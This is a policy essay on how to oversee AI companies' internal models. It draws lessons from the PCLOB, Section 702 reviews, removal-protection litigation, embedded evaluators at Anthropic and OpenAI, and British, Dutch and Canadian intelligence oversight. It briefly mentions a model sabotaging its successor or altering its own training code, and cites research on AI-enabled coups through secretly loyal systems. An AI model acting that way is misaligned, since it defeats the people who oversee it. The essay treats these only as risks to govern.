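The PCLOB began inside the White House. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission recommended that someone in the executive branch watch over civil liberties as the government gained new powers against terrorism, and Congress created the board that December. The president could dismiss its members at will. In 2007 the White House made more than 200 changes to the board's first report to Congress, and Lanny Davis, the board's only Democrat, resigned in protest.

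Congress rebuilt the board that summer as an independent agency. All five members now need Senate confirmation, and three make a quorum, the minimum for official business. The new board didn't have one until August 2012, because two presidents were slow to nominate members and the Senate was slow to confirm them. It lost its quorum in 2017 and went without one for more than a year.

Only the PCLOB's chair works full-time. The other four members are paid by the day, and the law limits how many days they can work each year.

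When its work requires it, the board may see any agency's documents, including classified ones, and question the agency's staff. If officials refuse, the board can complain to the head of the agency. To get records from a private company, it must ask the attorney general to issue a subpoena. An attorney general who refuses must explain why in writing and notify the judiciary committees of Congress.

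The PCLOB reviews existing counterterrorism programs and advises agencies on new ones. It can recommend that an agency end a program but cannot order the agency to do so.

The board that reviewed Section 702 in 2014 consisted of five lawyers, one of them a retired judge. Edward Felten, a computer scientist from Princeton, joined in 2018. A member like Felten can question engineers directly, tell colleagues whether the answers make sense, and vote, which a hired adviser can't do. But one part-time member can't test a complicated system alone, and at the end of 2023 the board listed only one technologist among its 25 staff.

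### Two reports on Section 702

The board first reviewed Section 702 after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about it in 2013. In July 2014 all five members agreed that the core of the program was legal and valuable, but thought parts of it came close to violating the Constitution.

The board made ten recommendations, including that NSA analysts write down why they expected each target to provide foreign intelligence and that the government give the FISA court a random sample of its targeting decisions. The board's members disagreed about searches of the collected messages for information about Americans. Patricia Wald and the chair, David Medine, wanted a judge to approve the search terms first, but the other three members did not.

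The board said that by February 2016 agencies had adopted each of the ten recommendations at least in part or had taken significant steps toward doing so. NSA analysts, for instance, began recording their reasons for choosing a target. The board had also asked for figures showing how many Americans' messages the program collected, but intelligence officials said in 2017 that they could not produce a reliable count.

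The second report, in September 2023, made 19 recommendations and divided the board along party lines. All five members wanted Congress to renew Section 702. But the three Democrats, Felten, Sharon Bradford Franklin and Travis LeBlanc, said agencies should need a judge's approval before reading the results of a search for an American. The two Republicans, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, opposed this requirement, and President Biden's White House called it unworkable.

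In April 2024 a similar requirement failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 vote. Congress did give outside lawyers and experts a larger role in the FISA court's yearly reviews, as the board's majority had also recommended.

FBI searches for Americans have fallen sharply. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the FBI made more than 57,000 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The board deserves only part of the credit, since the FBI had begun tightening its own rules in 2021.

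In both reports, the recommendations that succeeded were mostly ones that agencies could carry out without giving up anything they valued. For the same reason, an AI company would probably accept a board's advice to keep better logs. It might well refuse advice to stop using an internal model to build the next one, because complying could put it months behind its rivals.

### From surveillance to AI companies

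*An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, a Biden-era Just Security article, proposes the PCLOB as a model for overseeing AI, but only AI that the government's security agencies use. The White House budget office had told agencies to manage the risks of AI systems that could affect people's rights or safety, but exempted national security systems. People harmed by these systems seldom find out, and secrecy makes it hard for them to sue. The article concludes that someone with access to the secret files has to check the systems for them.

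Congress could expand the PCLOB or create a new body, but Just Security does not think the existing board could do the job. Its mandate covers only terrorism, so it might miss AI that agencies use to hunt for foreign spies. Its 2023 budget was $12.3 million, compared with $214.9 million for the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. Most members left after about three years, and only one had served a full six-year term, which Just Security attributes partly to the posts being part-time.

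The proposed AI board would have full-time members, including experts in machine learning, and could pay its technical staff more than ordinary federal salaries. A senior official in each agency would have to tell the board about every AI system the agency uses or plans to use for national security work. The board would have access to the models, their training data and their test results. It could recommend that an agency stop using a system whose benefits did not clearly outweigh the risks to people's rights.

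The board would also have to seek the release of its reports. The PCLOB drew criticism, including from one of its members, for not seeking to declassify its report on XKeyscore, an NSA search program.

A board that examined private companies would need several more changes. According to Just Security, subpoenas are likely to matter more for AI because private developers hold much of the information. But under the PCLOB's rules, an attorney general who wanted faster AI development could refuse to issue them. Congress would have to give the board its own right to enter companies and inspect their internal models. Congress would also have to define when a company must tell the board about a new model, and set penalties for board members or staff who leaked what they saw.

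The board would also need a new purpose. The PCLOB balances counterterrorism against privacy and civil liberties, but many of the dangers of internal AI have little to do with terrorism or civil liberties. For example, a model that sabotages its successor may not harm anyone's privacy. Congress would have to specify which risks the board should consider and how to weigh them against the benefits of faster research.

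The PCLOB publishes as much as it can without revealing classified information. For an AI board, the main limits on publication would be trade secrets and technical details that might help an attacker. The board, not the company, should have the final say on what to withhold.

It would also be hard to find members without conflicts of interest. Many people who understand the most advanced models have worked for one of the developers or own shares in one. Congress could require members to sell those shares and wait several years before taking a job at a developer, though some of the best candidates would then decline. University researchers like Felten would be easier to recruit, but few of them have worked with a developer's unreleased models.

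### The dismissals and the lost quorum

On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, the White House told the board's three Democrats to resign within two days or lose their posts. Felten and LeBlanc refused, and Trump dismissed them and Franklin, the chair, who had only days left on the board. DiZinno's seat was already vacant, so Williams was the only member left. She had served in the Justice Department during Trump's first term.

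Felten and LeBlanc sued in February, claiming that the "sole purpose and sole result" of the dismissals was to deprive the board of a quorum and keep Congress and the public uninformed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* notes that Trump had nominated both men in 2018.

The main question in the case was whether the members had removal protection, a legal rule that the president can dismiss an official only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty. The 2007 law doesn't mention such a rule for the PCLOB. MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025) sets out the members' argument that Congress implied one when it gave them fixed terms and deleted the words saying they served at the president's pleasure. MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not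 grant PCLOB members removal* (2025) reports the Justice Department's reply that the statute contained no clear protection.

In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, who had once led the FISA court, ordered the government to reinstate the members. Six weeks later the federal appeals court in Washington suspended his order. It reasoned that the president can normally remove officials at this level unless a statute clearly provides otherwise.

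Felten and LeBlanc warned that the board could not do its job without a quorum. The D.C. Circuit (2025) answered that the Supreme Court had recently faced the same argument about other agencies and still let the dismissals stand while those cases continued. The appeals court then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a similar dispute about the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025).

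The Supreme Court ruled for Trump in that case in June 2026, but the board's own case was still open on November 13. That day, James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the appeals court to side with the members. Four days later, a panel of the same court heard arguments about Trump's power to remove members of two little-known boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*). The judges may soon clarify how the Supreme Court's ruling applies to small agencies.

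Even if LeBlanc and Felten won completely, it would be too late to restore the board's quorum. Under Walton's order, Felten could have stayed until January 2026 at the latest. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but he and Williams would still be one member short.

Williams and LeBlanc disagree about how much the board can do in the meantime. In October 2024, while it still had a quorum, the board adopted a policy for periods without one. Williams said the policy lets staff continue projects the board has already approved and publish the results as long as one member remains. In Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*, LeBlanc replied that a lone member can issue a statement only in her own name. According to The Record, the board also can't open or close projects without a quorum.

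The policy's first big test came in April 2026, when the staff issued a new report on Section 702 while Williams was the only board member. The staff found the program valuable and said that recent reforms had improved compliance. They also suggested that FBI agents might now be too hesitant to run searches about Americans and could miss threats as a result.

Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called it "a BethCLOB report," Nextgov reported. A board spokesperson answered that the staff had followed the 2024 policy.

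The staff may be right about the FBI. Its searches fell by almost 90 percent in two years, and some of the searches it didn't run could have been useful. But in 2023 readers could compare the opinions of five members who had all seen the secret files, while in 2026 no board member was left to dissent. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Congress is now deciding whether to renew Section 702, but Congress has no recent report from a full, bipartisan board to consult.

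Williams's term ended in January 2026, and a member may stay for at most a year afterward without a new appointment. Unless the president and the Senate act, the board could have no members by February 2027.

### What Congress can still promise a board

Before June 2026, Congress could have some confidence that courts would uphold a law protecting an AI board's members from dismissal by the president. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court had allowed Congress to limit the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Congress had set similar limits for dozens of other boards.

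Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without giving any of the reasons the law required. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the law's limits on dismissing commissioners were unconstitutional. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that because the Constitution grants executive power to the president alone, the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses that power at the top of an agency. The Court said an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties," such as by regulating or suing them.

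Giving an AI board stronger powers would therefore leave its members less protected from dismissal. A board that could set binding safety rules for companies, fine them or halt a model would be using executive power, so the president could dismiss its members at any time. The same might be true of a board that could only demand companies' records, because it too would be acting against private parties.

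Protection from removal has a better chance of surviving in court if a board only gives advice. The PCLOB can't compel anyone to do anything, and before *Slaughter* some judges had suggested that purely advisory bodies might be the last ones whose members Congress could protect. But Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, "If anything more is left of Humphrey's, the Court overrules it," according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Congress should still write explicit protection for the members of an advisory AI board, though it couldn't be sure that the courts would uphold it. The PCLOB's members lost in 2025 largely because their statute had no such protection.

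Exceptions will be hard to get. The Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors on the day it decided *Slaughter*, but it did so because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition," which a new AI board would lack. Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter* reports that in October the justices declined to hear a challenge from Gwynne Wilcox, whom Trump had dismissed from the National Labor Relations Board. The Court also left open whether Congress may give removal protection to judges of courts outside Article III, such as the Tax Court, so an AI licensing court of that kind would face the same uncertainty.

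Congress can still influence how a board works. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require Senate confirmation, a quorum, or a supermajority for important votes. If three of a board's five members came from the president's party, a four-vote rule would require at least one member of the other party to agree.

These rules suit a regulator better than a watchdog. A quorum requirement can keep a president from using a regulator's powers through one loyal member. But a watchdog is useful only when it can act, and the same requirement lets a president stop its work by dismissing members and not replacing them. A supermajority rule has the same weakness.

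An AI law could reduce the damage by letting staff open new reviews when the board lacks a quorum and send their findings directly to a cleared committee of Congress. It could also require the president to give Congress notice and reasons before dismissing a member, though a similar rule did not stop the president from dismissing inspectors general in 2025.

A bolder option is to place the board in the legislative branch. In *Buckley v. Valeo*, the Supreme Court barred Congress's appointees from suing to enforce federal law but said they could still gather information and report on it. The Government Accountability Office already belongs to Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head. An AI board there could use Congress's power to demand information to read companies' files, and it could publish its findings without fear of White House retaliation. But it could not halt a model itself,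 and congressional leaders could defund it, as they did the Office of Technology Assessment.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The nearest thing to a working expert board for AI is private. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced it was giving six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, roughly the same access as its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) links the decision to the White House accord and to the company's chief executive's promise a month earlier of stronger outside assessment.

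The METR team has Anthropic laptops and desks, and about the same internal tools as the company's risk staff. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. This access goes further than the pilot study early in the year, in which four companies let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

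METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. If METR objects, readers would at least know that the two disagreed.

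OpenAI followed in mid-November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, and two groups that study how AI models work internally, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) explains that each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

| | PCLOB with a quorum | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
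|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The president, with the Senate's consent | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What the public may not see | Classified information | Information in categories set in advance | Information that OpenAI considers confidential |
| Whom they answer to | The president and Congress | METR, under terms agreed with Anthropic | Their own organizations, under terms agreed with OpenAI |

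The private evaluators have advantages over the PCLOB. They work with the models every day, a president can't dismiss them, and they didn't have to wait for a new law. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine, which is a sensible first step toward preventing conflicts of interest.

Critics doubt that the arrangement is a serious check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of them. Gyges suggests that METR might have to decline the job if it were held to the rules for financial auditors.

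METR's record offers some reassurance about its independence. It publicly criticized Anthropic's February risk report, and Anthropic gave it more access afterward. But Anthropic chose to do so, and another company might respond differently to a bad review.

Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners inside large banks. But a bank can't send its examiners away, because the law gives them access, whereas METR depends on Anthropic for access. If the METR team found something alarming in an internal model, it could publish a warning, but it could not order Anthropic to stop using the model, and it has no legal duty to tell Congress.

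Congress could turn this access into a right. It could require the largest developers to admit evaluators approved by a public board, forbid them from ending the arrangement over a critical finding, and require them to admit a second team if the first team's results are disputed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, who thinks expert evaluators and repeatable tests matter too.

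## The case for dividing the work among several bodies

President Trump's dismissals of PCLOB members would have ended independent review of surveillance if no other outside body had had access to the files. But the FISA court kept ruling on surveillance programs and finding fault with them. A president, a hostile Congress or a determined industry could disable a single AI overseer just as quickly, which is one reason to divide the work among several bodies.

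The other reason to divide the work is that it consists of different jobs, which need different qualities. Whoever decides whether a company may let a model train its successor should be hard to pressure. Checking whether the company then kept its promises takes technical skill and months of work. Voters should be able to replace whoever decides how much risk the country should accept. A judge has the first of these qualities, an engineer the second and a senator the third, but each usually lacks the other two.

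### Different decisions need different people

The Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, has twice compared the main kinds of overseer. Its *Report on the Democratic oversight of the Security Services* (2007) covered domestic security agencies, and its *Update of the 2007 Report on the Democratic Oversight* (2015) added agencies that intercept communications in bulk. Overseeing these agencies is more like overseeing AI development, because politicians and lawyers struggle to understand the technology.

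The commission argued in 2007 that legislators should help oversee security agencies because legislators pass the laws that give these agencies their powers and money. Without democratic scrutiny, an agency may also come to serve one party or a narrow interest. But a parliament usually depends on the executive for what it can see, according to passages that the European Court of Human Rights quoted in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016).

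By 2015 the Venice Commission had more doubts about parliaments. It said their members had little time for oversight and needed technical experts to understand interception. Agencies also feared leaks, especially in countries where parliamentary privilege rules out security checks on members. The commission found it "revealing" that the main official criticism of the NSA's surveillance had come from the PCLOB rather than the congressional intelligence committees.

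An agency that needs a judge's permission has to go "outside of itself" and convince an independent person, as the Venice Commission put it in a passage quoted in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary*. That discourages weak requests. But judges who approve bulk interception seldom learn what came of it, because the results rarely lead to a trial. In 2015 the commission criticized the American system because the FISA court set conditions on the NSA's programs, but no outside body checked whether the agency obeyed them.

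Expert bodies have more time than members of parliament and less reason to grandstand, and their members can serve longer terms. The commission warned in 2007 that the law must define an expert body's task carefully, to avoid both disputes about its mandate and overlap with judges and ministers. In 2015 it added that experts need direct access to an agency's databases, as well as staff who can make spot checks. Small oversight offices have trouble keeping such staff because they can offer few promotions.

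The commission matched each decision in an interception program to the people best suited to make it. A political body should discuss which threats are important enough to collect intelligence about, and later judge whether the program is worth having. Approving particular search terms resembles approving a warrant, so a judge can do it, but it also takes knowledge of foreign policy and intelligence methods. Few people have that knowledge as well as legal expertise, so the commission thought it easier to create a mixed body of judges and other experts. It wanted an independent expert agency to check afterward how analysts handled the data.

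Oversight of AI companies' internal work can be divided in a similar way. Congress could decide which internal uses are dangerous enough to need permission, a judge or mixed panel could decide whether a particular model may have a particular power, and engineers could compare the company's logs with what it told the judge or panel.

Sweden had one of the two systems that the Venice Commission liked best. A special court of former judges and former politicians approves the search terms. A separate inspectorate controls the physical point where telephone companies deliver the data, and it can stop a search and order the material destroyed. But in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Sweden's system violated the right to privacy, partly because the inspectorate supervised the surveillance and then had to review complaints about work in which it had taken part. An AI overseer whose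 staff helped a company design its safeguards would have the same conflict when it judged them.

### Britain: ministers, judges and a technical panel

British ministers once approved intelligence warrants on their own. The Venice Commission observed that ministers with many other duties would depend almost entirely on their civil servants. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a judge must now also approve most of the intrusive warrants that a minister signs, an arrangement called the "double lock." In an emergency the minister can act at once, but a judge must review the decision within three working days.

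The judges, called Judicial Commissioners, belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). All have held high judicial office. The prime minister appoints them for three-year terms on the recommendation of the Lord Chancellor and the heads of the judiciary, and can normally remove one only if both houses of Parliament agree. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) reports a reduction from 15 judges to 13, each of whom works 80 days a year.

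In 2024 the Judicial Commissioners refused 13 applications and asked for more information on 93. In most of those cases, the applicant supplied enough information or revised the request, and the judge approved it. As with the FISA court, the number of refusals understates the judges' influence, and it doesn't show how much difference they made.

A Technology Advisory Panel helps them. Computer Weekly describes its members as academics, former spies and technical experts. The chair, Muffy Calder, is a computer scientist who has worked on AI. The six members don't vote on warrants, but in 2024 some joined inspections at MI5 and the other intelligence agencies. The panel also wrote a framework for judging whether an AI model used in an investigation intrudes too much on privacy. IPCO (2025) presents the framework as a practical aid to decision-makers that does not replace the legal test. An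 American AI court could adopt this arrangement easily, but a judge who doesn't see that a request raises a technical problem may never ask the panel about it.

IPCO also has inspectors, who look for problems that no warrant application would reveal. They carried out 393 inspections in 2024. After IPCO asked MI5 and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, to audit their portable devices, both were unable to find a considerable number of their USB sticks, tablets and laptops. Some might have held top secret material, though most of the missing devices were encrypted or needed a PIN. The agencies have since tightened their tracking. Similarly, a judge who only approved uses of an AI model might not ask who had copied its weights.

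IPCO has had trouble getting documents that it has a legal right to see. During an inspection of the Foreign Office in November 2023, it learned of papers that officials had cited in certain requests for authorization, and asked to see them. The foreign secretary refused in July 2024, the first refusal the commissioner had ever received from a public authority. The commissioner sent a formal request under his power to compel disclosure, and a new foreign secretary handed over the papers that September, ten months after the inspection.

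The Home Office funds IPCO, which reviews the Home Office's warrants. The home secretary gave IPCO £15.31 million for 2025–26, about 4 percent less than the year before. Its workload is growing, with requests for communications data (records of who contacted whom and when) rising by 31.5 percent between 2020 and 2024. IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. Nobody has accused the Home Office of using the budget to punish the judges, but Congress could avoid that suspicion by funding an AI overseer through a department it doesn't oversee.

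Members of Parliament have a separate role through the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), which examines the agencies' policies, spending and operations. The committee is the weakest part of the British system. Parliament appoints its members, but the prime minister nominates them and can keep sensitive material out of the committee's reports. In December 2025 the ISC (2025) complained of the "long-standing inadequacy" of its governance, resources and remit, but welcomed the first signs that the government would act. Democratic Audit's *How democratically accountable are the UK's security and intelligence services?* cites an earlier parliamentary warning that such committees may defer to ministers and intelligence chiefs.

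### The Netherlands: an expert with a vote

The Dutch gave a technical expert a vote on whether an operation may begin. Until 2018, Dutch ministers approved interception, and an expert committee called the CTIVD reviewed operations only after they had taken place. The CTIVD could read the agencies' classified files, and in its first report on bulk surveillance it questioned whether existing practice was legal. The Venice Commission notes that the committee also criticized the agencies for failing to document why they needed particular operations.

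A law that took effect in May 2018 added a second body, the TIB, which reviews the most intrusive operations before they start. At least two of its three members must have long experience as judges. The other seat has gone to technical experts, first Ronald Prins, a founder of the security company Fox-IT, and then Bert Hubert, a software developer. An agency that wants to hack a computer needs the minister's permission, and the TIB then decides whether that permission was lawful. If the TIB rules that it was not, the agency may not proceed. In an emergency the agency can start with the minister's permission alone, but it must stop and destroy the data if the TIB later objects.

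The TIB rejected only a few percent of requests in most years, but the intelligence services complained that the process was too slow and rigid for cyber operations. Foreign hackers move quickly between servers, and Dutch agents who had permission to watch one server might need a new request, a minister's signature and a TIB ruling to watch the next. By then the hackers could have moved again. The services also said that the TIB's demand for narrowly targeted interception kept them from exploring cable traffic to locate threats.

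The Netherlands Court of Audit found in April 2021 that the law had made the services less effective, but it also blamed the government for failing to work out beforehand what the law would demand of them. Some of the delay therefore came from poor preparation rather than from the review itself. An AI law could cause the same trouble if Congress required permission for internal models before anyone had tested how long an application takes to write.

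Parliament changed the rules in 2024 with a temporary law that applies to investigations of countries with offensive cyber programs, such as Russia and China. The TIB still has to approve an operation at the start. After that, the agencies can often follow the same target to a new server without another ruling, provided they notify the CTIVD. In return, the CTIVD gained the power to halt such an operation and order the agencies to delete the data. The law also lets ministers appeal binding decisions by either body to the highest administrative court.

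Hubert had resigned from the TIB in September 2022 in protest because the plan moved so much power from prior approval to later review. His objection is reasonable, since a reviewer who stops an operation after a week cannot undo what the agency has learned by then. But the earlier system could have pushed the services to write broader requests or to give up on operations that the TIB would have approved. The compromise depends on the CTIVD having enough technical staff to read the notices as they arrive.

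The Dutch change is the best precedent for supervising AI models that change from day to day. A company could get approval for a model and a purpose, make ordinary changes without asking again, and report each one to reviewers who could stop the work. Some changes would still need a new ruling, such as letting the model alter its own training code. That would make it in some ways a different system, whereas a hacker who moves to another server is still the same target.

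### Canada: three bodies with separate powers

Canada separates the three jobs most clearly. Since 2019 an Intelligence Commissioner, who must be a retired judge, has reviewed certain permissions that ministers give to the country's signals intelligence agency and its domestic security service. The commissioner decides whether the minister's conclusions were reasonable, normally within 30 days. The activity cannot begin without approval, except in some emergencies. The commissioner publishes redacted decisions and has sometimes approved only part of what a minister wanted.

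The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) investigates afterward. It has up to seven members, who can examine national security work in any federal department and see almost any document except cabinet secrets. NSIRA can't order anyone to stop, but it can investigate without being asked.

A Canadian case from 2020 shows how a court and a review agency can complement each other. A federal judge, Patrick Gleeson, found that the domestic security service had failed to tell the court that some information in its warrant applications probably came from illegal activity. He could rebuke the service, but one court case could not explain why its staff and lawyers kept making such mistakes, so he called for an outside review. The government gave the job to the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), which interviewed the people involved and in 2022 reported deep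 problems in how the service and the Justice Department prepared warrants and legal advice. Similarly, a court that found an AI company's application misleading could send the case to an expert agency.

Elected politicians take part through the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP), which has members from both houses and several parties. All members hold security clearances, and under the 2017 law that created the committee, they cannot rely on parliamentary privilege if they leak. Ryan Alford, a law professor, has challenged that rule up to the Supreme Court of Canada. Congress probably could not adopt the same rule, because the US Constitution protects members' speech. NSICOP is also less independent than its American counterparts. The prime minister chooses its members and can remove sensitive passages from its reports, and ministers can withhold some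 information from it.

| | Britain | Netherlands | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves some work in advance | Judicial Commissioners, after a minister | TIB, after a minister | Intelligence Commissioner, after a minister |
| Investigates later | IPCO's inspectors | CTIVD | NSIRA |
| Represents voters | ISC | A committee of party leaders in parliament | NSICOP |
| Can a technical expert vote on approval? | No, the panel only advises | Yes | No |

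In all three countries, a minister gives permission before the judge or board reviews it, so an elected government has to take responsibility first. In the United States, an agency head could take the minister's role by approving a company's plan before it went to an independent panel. But all three systems oversee government agencies, and none has shown that it could get records from a private company whose lawyers resisted.

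### When the technology is as opaque as the agency

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, explains in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025) why AI makes these arrangements harder to run. Outsiders already can't see what national security agencies do. AI adds a second obstacle, because even the officials inside may not be able to tell why a system recommended a target or flagged a traveler. Deeks argues that this makes it harder to ensure that agencies act lawfully and competently, give reasons for their decisions and answer for their mistakes.

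Overseers of secret AI need more than a security clearance. Suppose a senator learns that an agency uses an AI system to pick out suspicious ships. The senator can read the contract and question the officials, but the officials may not know why the system chose one ship over another. An engineer who tested the system on thousands of past voyages could find that it too readily flags ships with a certain type of radio, but the engineer has no authority to decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

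Deeks treats Congress, the courts and the executive's own lawyers and inspectors general as the traditional checks, and thinks each needs more technical knowledge. She thinks bodies outside the federal government, such as technology companies and foreign allies, can also act as a check by refusing to help with uses of AI that they consider unlawful. She also proposes a framework law for the riskiest national security uses, modeled on the covert action law, which requires the president's personal approval and notice to Congress. Under such a law, a senior official would have to take responsibility before an agency used the system, and a second branch of government would be told about it.

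Her argument is mainly about government users, so it applies only partly to AI companies. Trade secrecy can hide a company's work as effectively as classification hides an agency's, and a company's engineers may understand their model no better than officials understand theirs. But technology companies cannot serve as an outside check on themselves, and a president has no general duty to approve what a private laboratory does.

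*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, gives a different reason to inform more than one branch. Like O'Keefe, the researchers worry that AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to help someone seize power. The danger grows if one group has exclusive access to the best systems or has secretly made them loyal to itself. Among other measures, the report recommends more oversight of frontier AI projects, with technical capacity in both the executive and the legislature.

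The case for dividing oversight rests on uncertainty about who might plot a coup. If only the White House can inspect a company's internal models, the check fails when the plotters are in the White House or have its support. A legislature that depends on White House briefings would fail too. But Congress could not stop a coup just by knowing about it, and a congressional leader could also be part of one.

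### What several overseers cost

Each additional cleared overseer could leak secrets. The best-known American leakers of recent years, such as Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, worked inside the system they exposed, and an AI company's own staff would outnumber its overseers. Overseers still bring a new risk, because an engineer who has examined several companies' secrets would be valuable to all of their rivals. Congress could limit the risk by giving different bodies different amounts of detail. A committee might learn that a model can direct its own training and that two tests went badly, while only the engineers would see how the training worked. Congress could also restrict the jobs those engineers may take afterward.

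Companies would reasonably object to answering the same questions many times. The Venice Commission cites the Department of Homeland Security, which at one point answered to 92 congressional committees and subcommittees, as an example of fragmented oversight. In March 2023, Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau asked both NSIRA and NSICOP to study foreign interference in elections. He also appointed a special rapporteur, and a public inquiry began that September.

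Canada's four overlapping inquiries into foreign interference had some value because they gave Canadians a second reading of the secret files, though two inquiries would have been enough for that. In 2024, the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians caused an uproar when it reported that some members of Parliament had knowingly or half-knowingly helped foreign states. Marie-Josée Hogue, the judge who led the public inquiry, later read the intelligence and found no evidence of traitors in Parliament.

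A single shared file can spare companies most of the repeated work. American banks send one standard quarterly report to a shared database, and several federal regulators use it. An AI developer could put its test results, incident reports and records of new permissions in one secure archive, and each overseer could open the parts it is legally allowed to see. The archive would be an obvious target for spies, so the most sensitive files might be safer on the company's premises. Overseers can also coordinate their work. Canada requires NSIRA and NSICOP to cooperate to avoid unnecessary duplication, and lets them share information. In Britain, IPCO and the data protection regulator carried out joint assessments of police records in 2024.

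Dividing the work can also leave gaps, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) describes one in British law. An intelligence agency must normally report a serious breach of personal data to the data protection regulator, unless the breach also counts as a certain kind of surveillance error, which falls to IPCO. But IPCO cannot enforce data protection law, so the regulator that can might never hear of the breach. In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan described a related problem at nuclear sites, where extra guards can weaken security because each one expects another to respond.

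The usual remedy is to make one named body responsible for each task and require the others to share what they find. For AI, a law could make the expert agency responsible for every internal model unless it had formally handed the case to another body. It could also require any overseer that learned of a serious incident to tell the others within a day.

Having several overseers makes a mistake less likely only if they don't all rely on the same evidence. Suppose three bodies each miss a dangerous change 30 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, all three will miss the same change about 3 percent of the time. But if all three rely on the same company summary and it leaves the change out, they will all miss it. A shared archive creates the same risk, so at least one overseer should gather evidence directly, by running tests or reading the original logs. Similarly, three bodies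 offer little protection against a president who can dismiss all their members at will.

Companies may seek out the most lenient overseer. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form so that the Office of Thrift Supervision, widely seen as a lenient regulator, would become its main federal supervisor. Countrywide came close to collapse within a year, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the office. An AI company could similarly brief a sympathetic committee in detail while sending the expert agency only a summary. A law could prevent this by assigning each kind of case to a specific body and requiring the company to give every overseer the same first notice.

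Delay is the hardest drawback to remove. If three bodies reviewed a model one after another and each took 30 days, the company would wait three months. The bodies could review the file at the same time, and the law could give only one of them the power to refuse, as Canada does with its Intelligence Commissioner. But a company or president that gained control of that one body could get any model approved, so another overseer would need at least the power to order a short halt while a court heard the dispute.

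## Accountability and independence: what two past secret programs show

If only one overseer can refuse permission, much depends on whom that overseer answers to. Voters can replace an elected official who does the job badly, but the official may use the job to help a party or defend a popular policy. A judge or a protected expert can make an unwelcome decision without losing the post, but that protection also makes it hard to correct one who is wrong or who has come to trust the people under review too much.

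Secrecy makes both elected and independent overseers harder to hold accountable. Voters can't punish politicians for failures they never hear about, and independent bodies escape much of the criticism they would normally face from losing parties, higher courts, journalists and other experts. Supporters of elected oversight argue that a politician at least has rivals who see the same files, though those rivals may be equally afraid of looking weak on security.

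Two secret American programs offer some evidence. From 2001 to 2015 the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and executive officials, committees of Congress, the FISA court and the PCLOB all examined the program at some point. In 1949 and 1950 a much smaller group decided whether the country should develop the hydrogen bomb at all.

### How the phone-records program began

In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to collect phone records in bulk. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Bush also let the agency collect similar data about internet messages and intercept some international communications without a warrant. He renewed the authorization every month or two.

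The first check was the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose lawyers tell the executive branch whether its plans are lawful. The White House relied on a single lower-level attorney there, John Yoo, whose superiors knew nothing of the program, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush-era surveillance went beyond wiretaps*. Inspectors general from five agencies later found that Yoo had left out key cases and legal provisions, and that his memos had not gone through the office's usual peer review, according to the National Security Archive's *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009).

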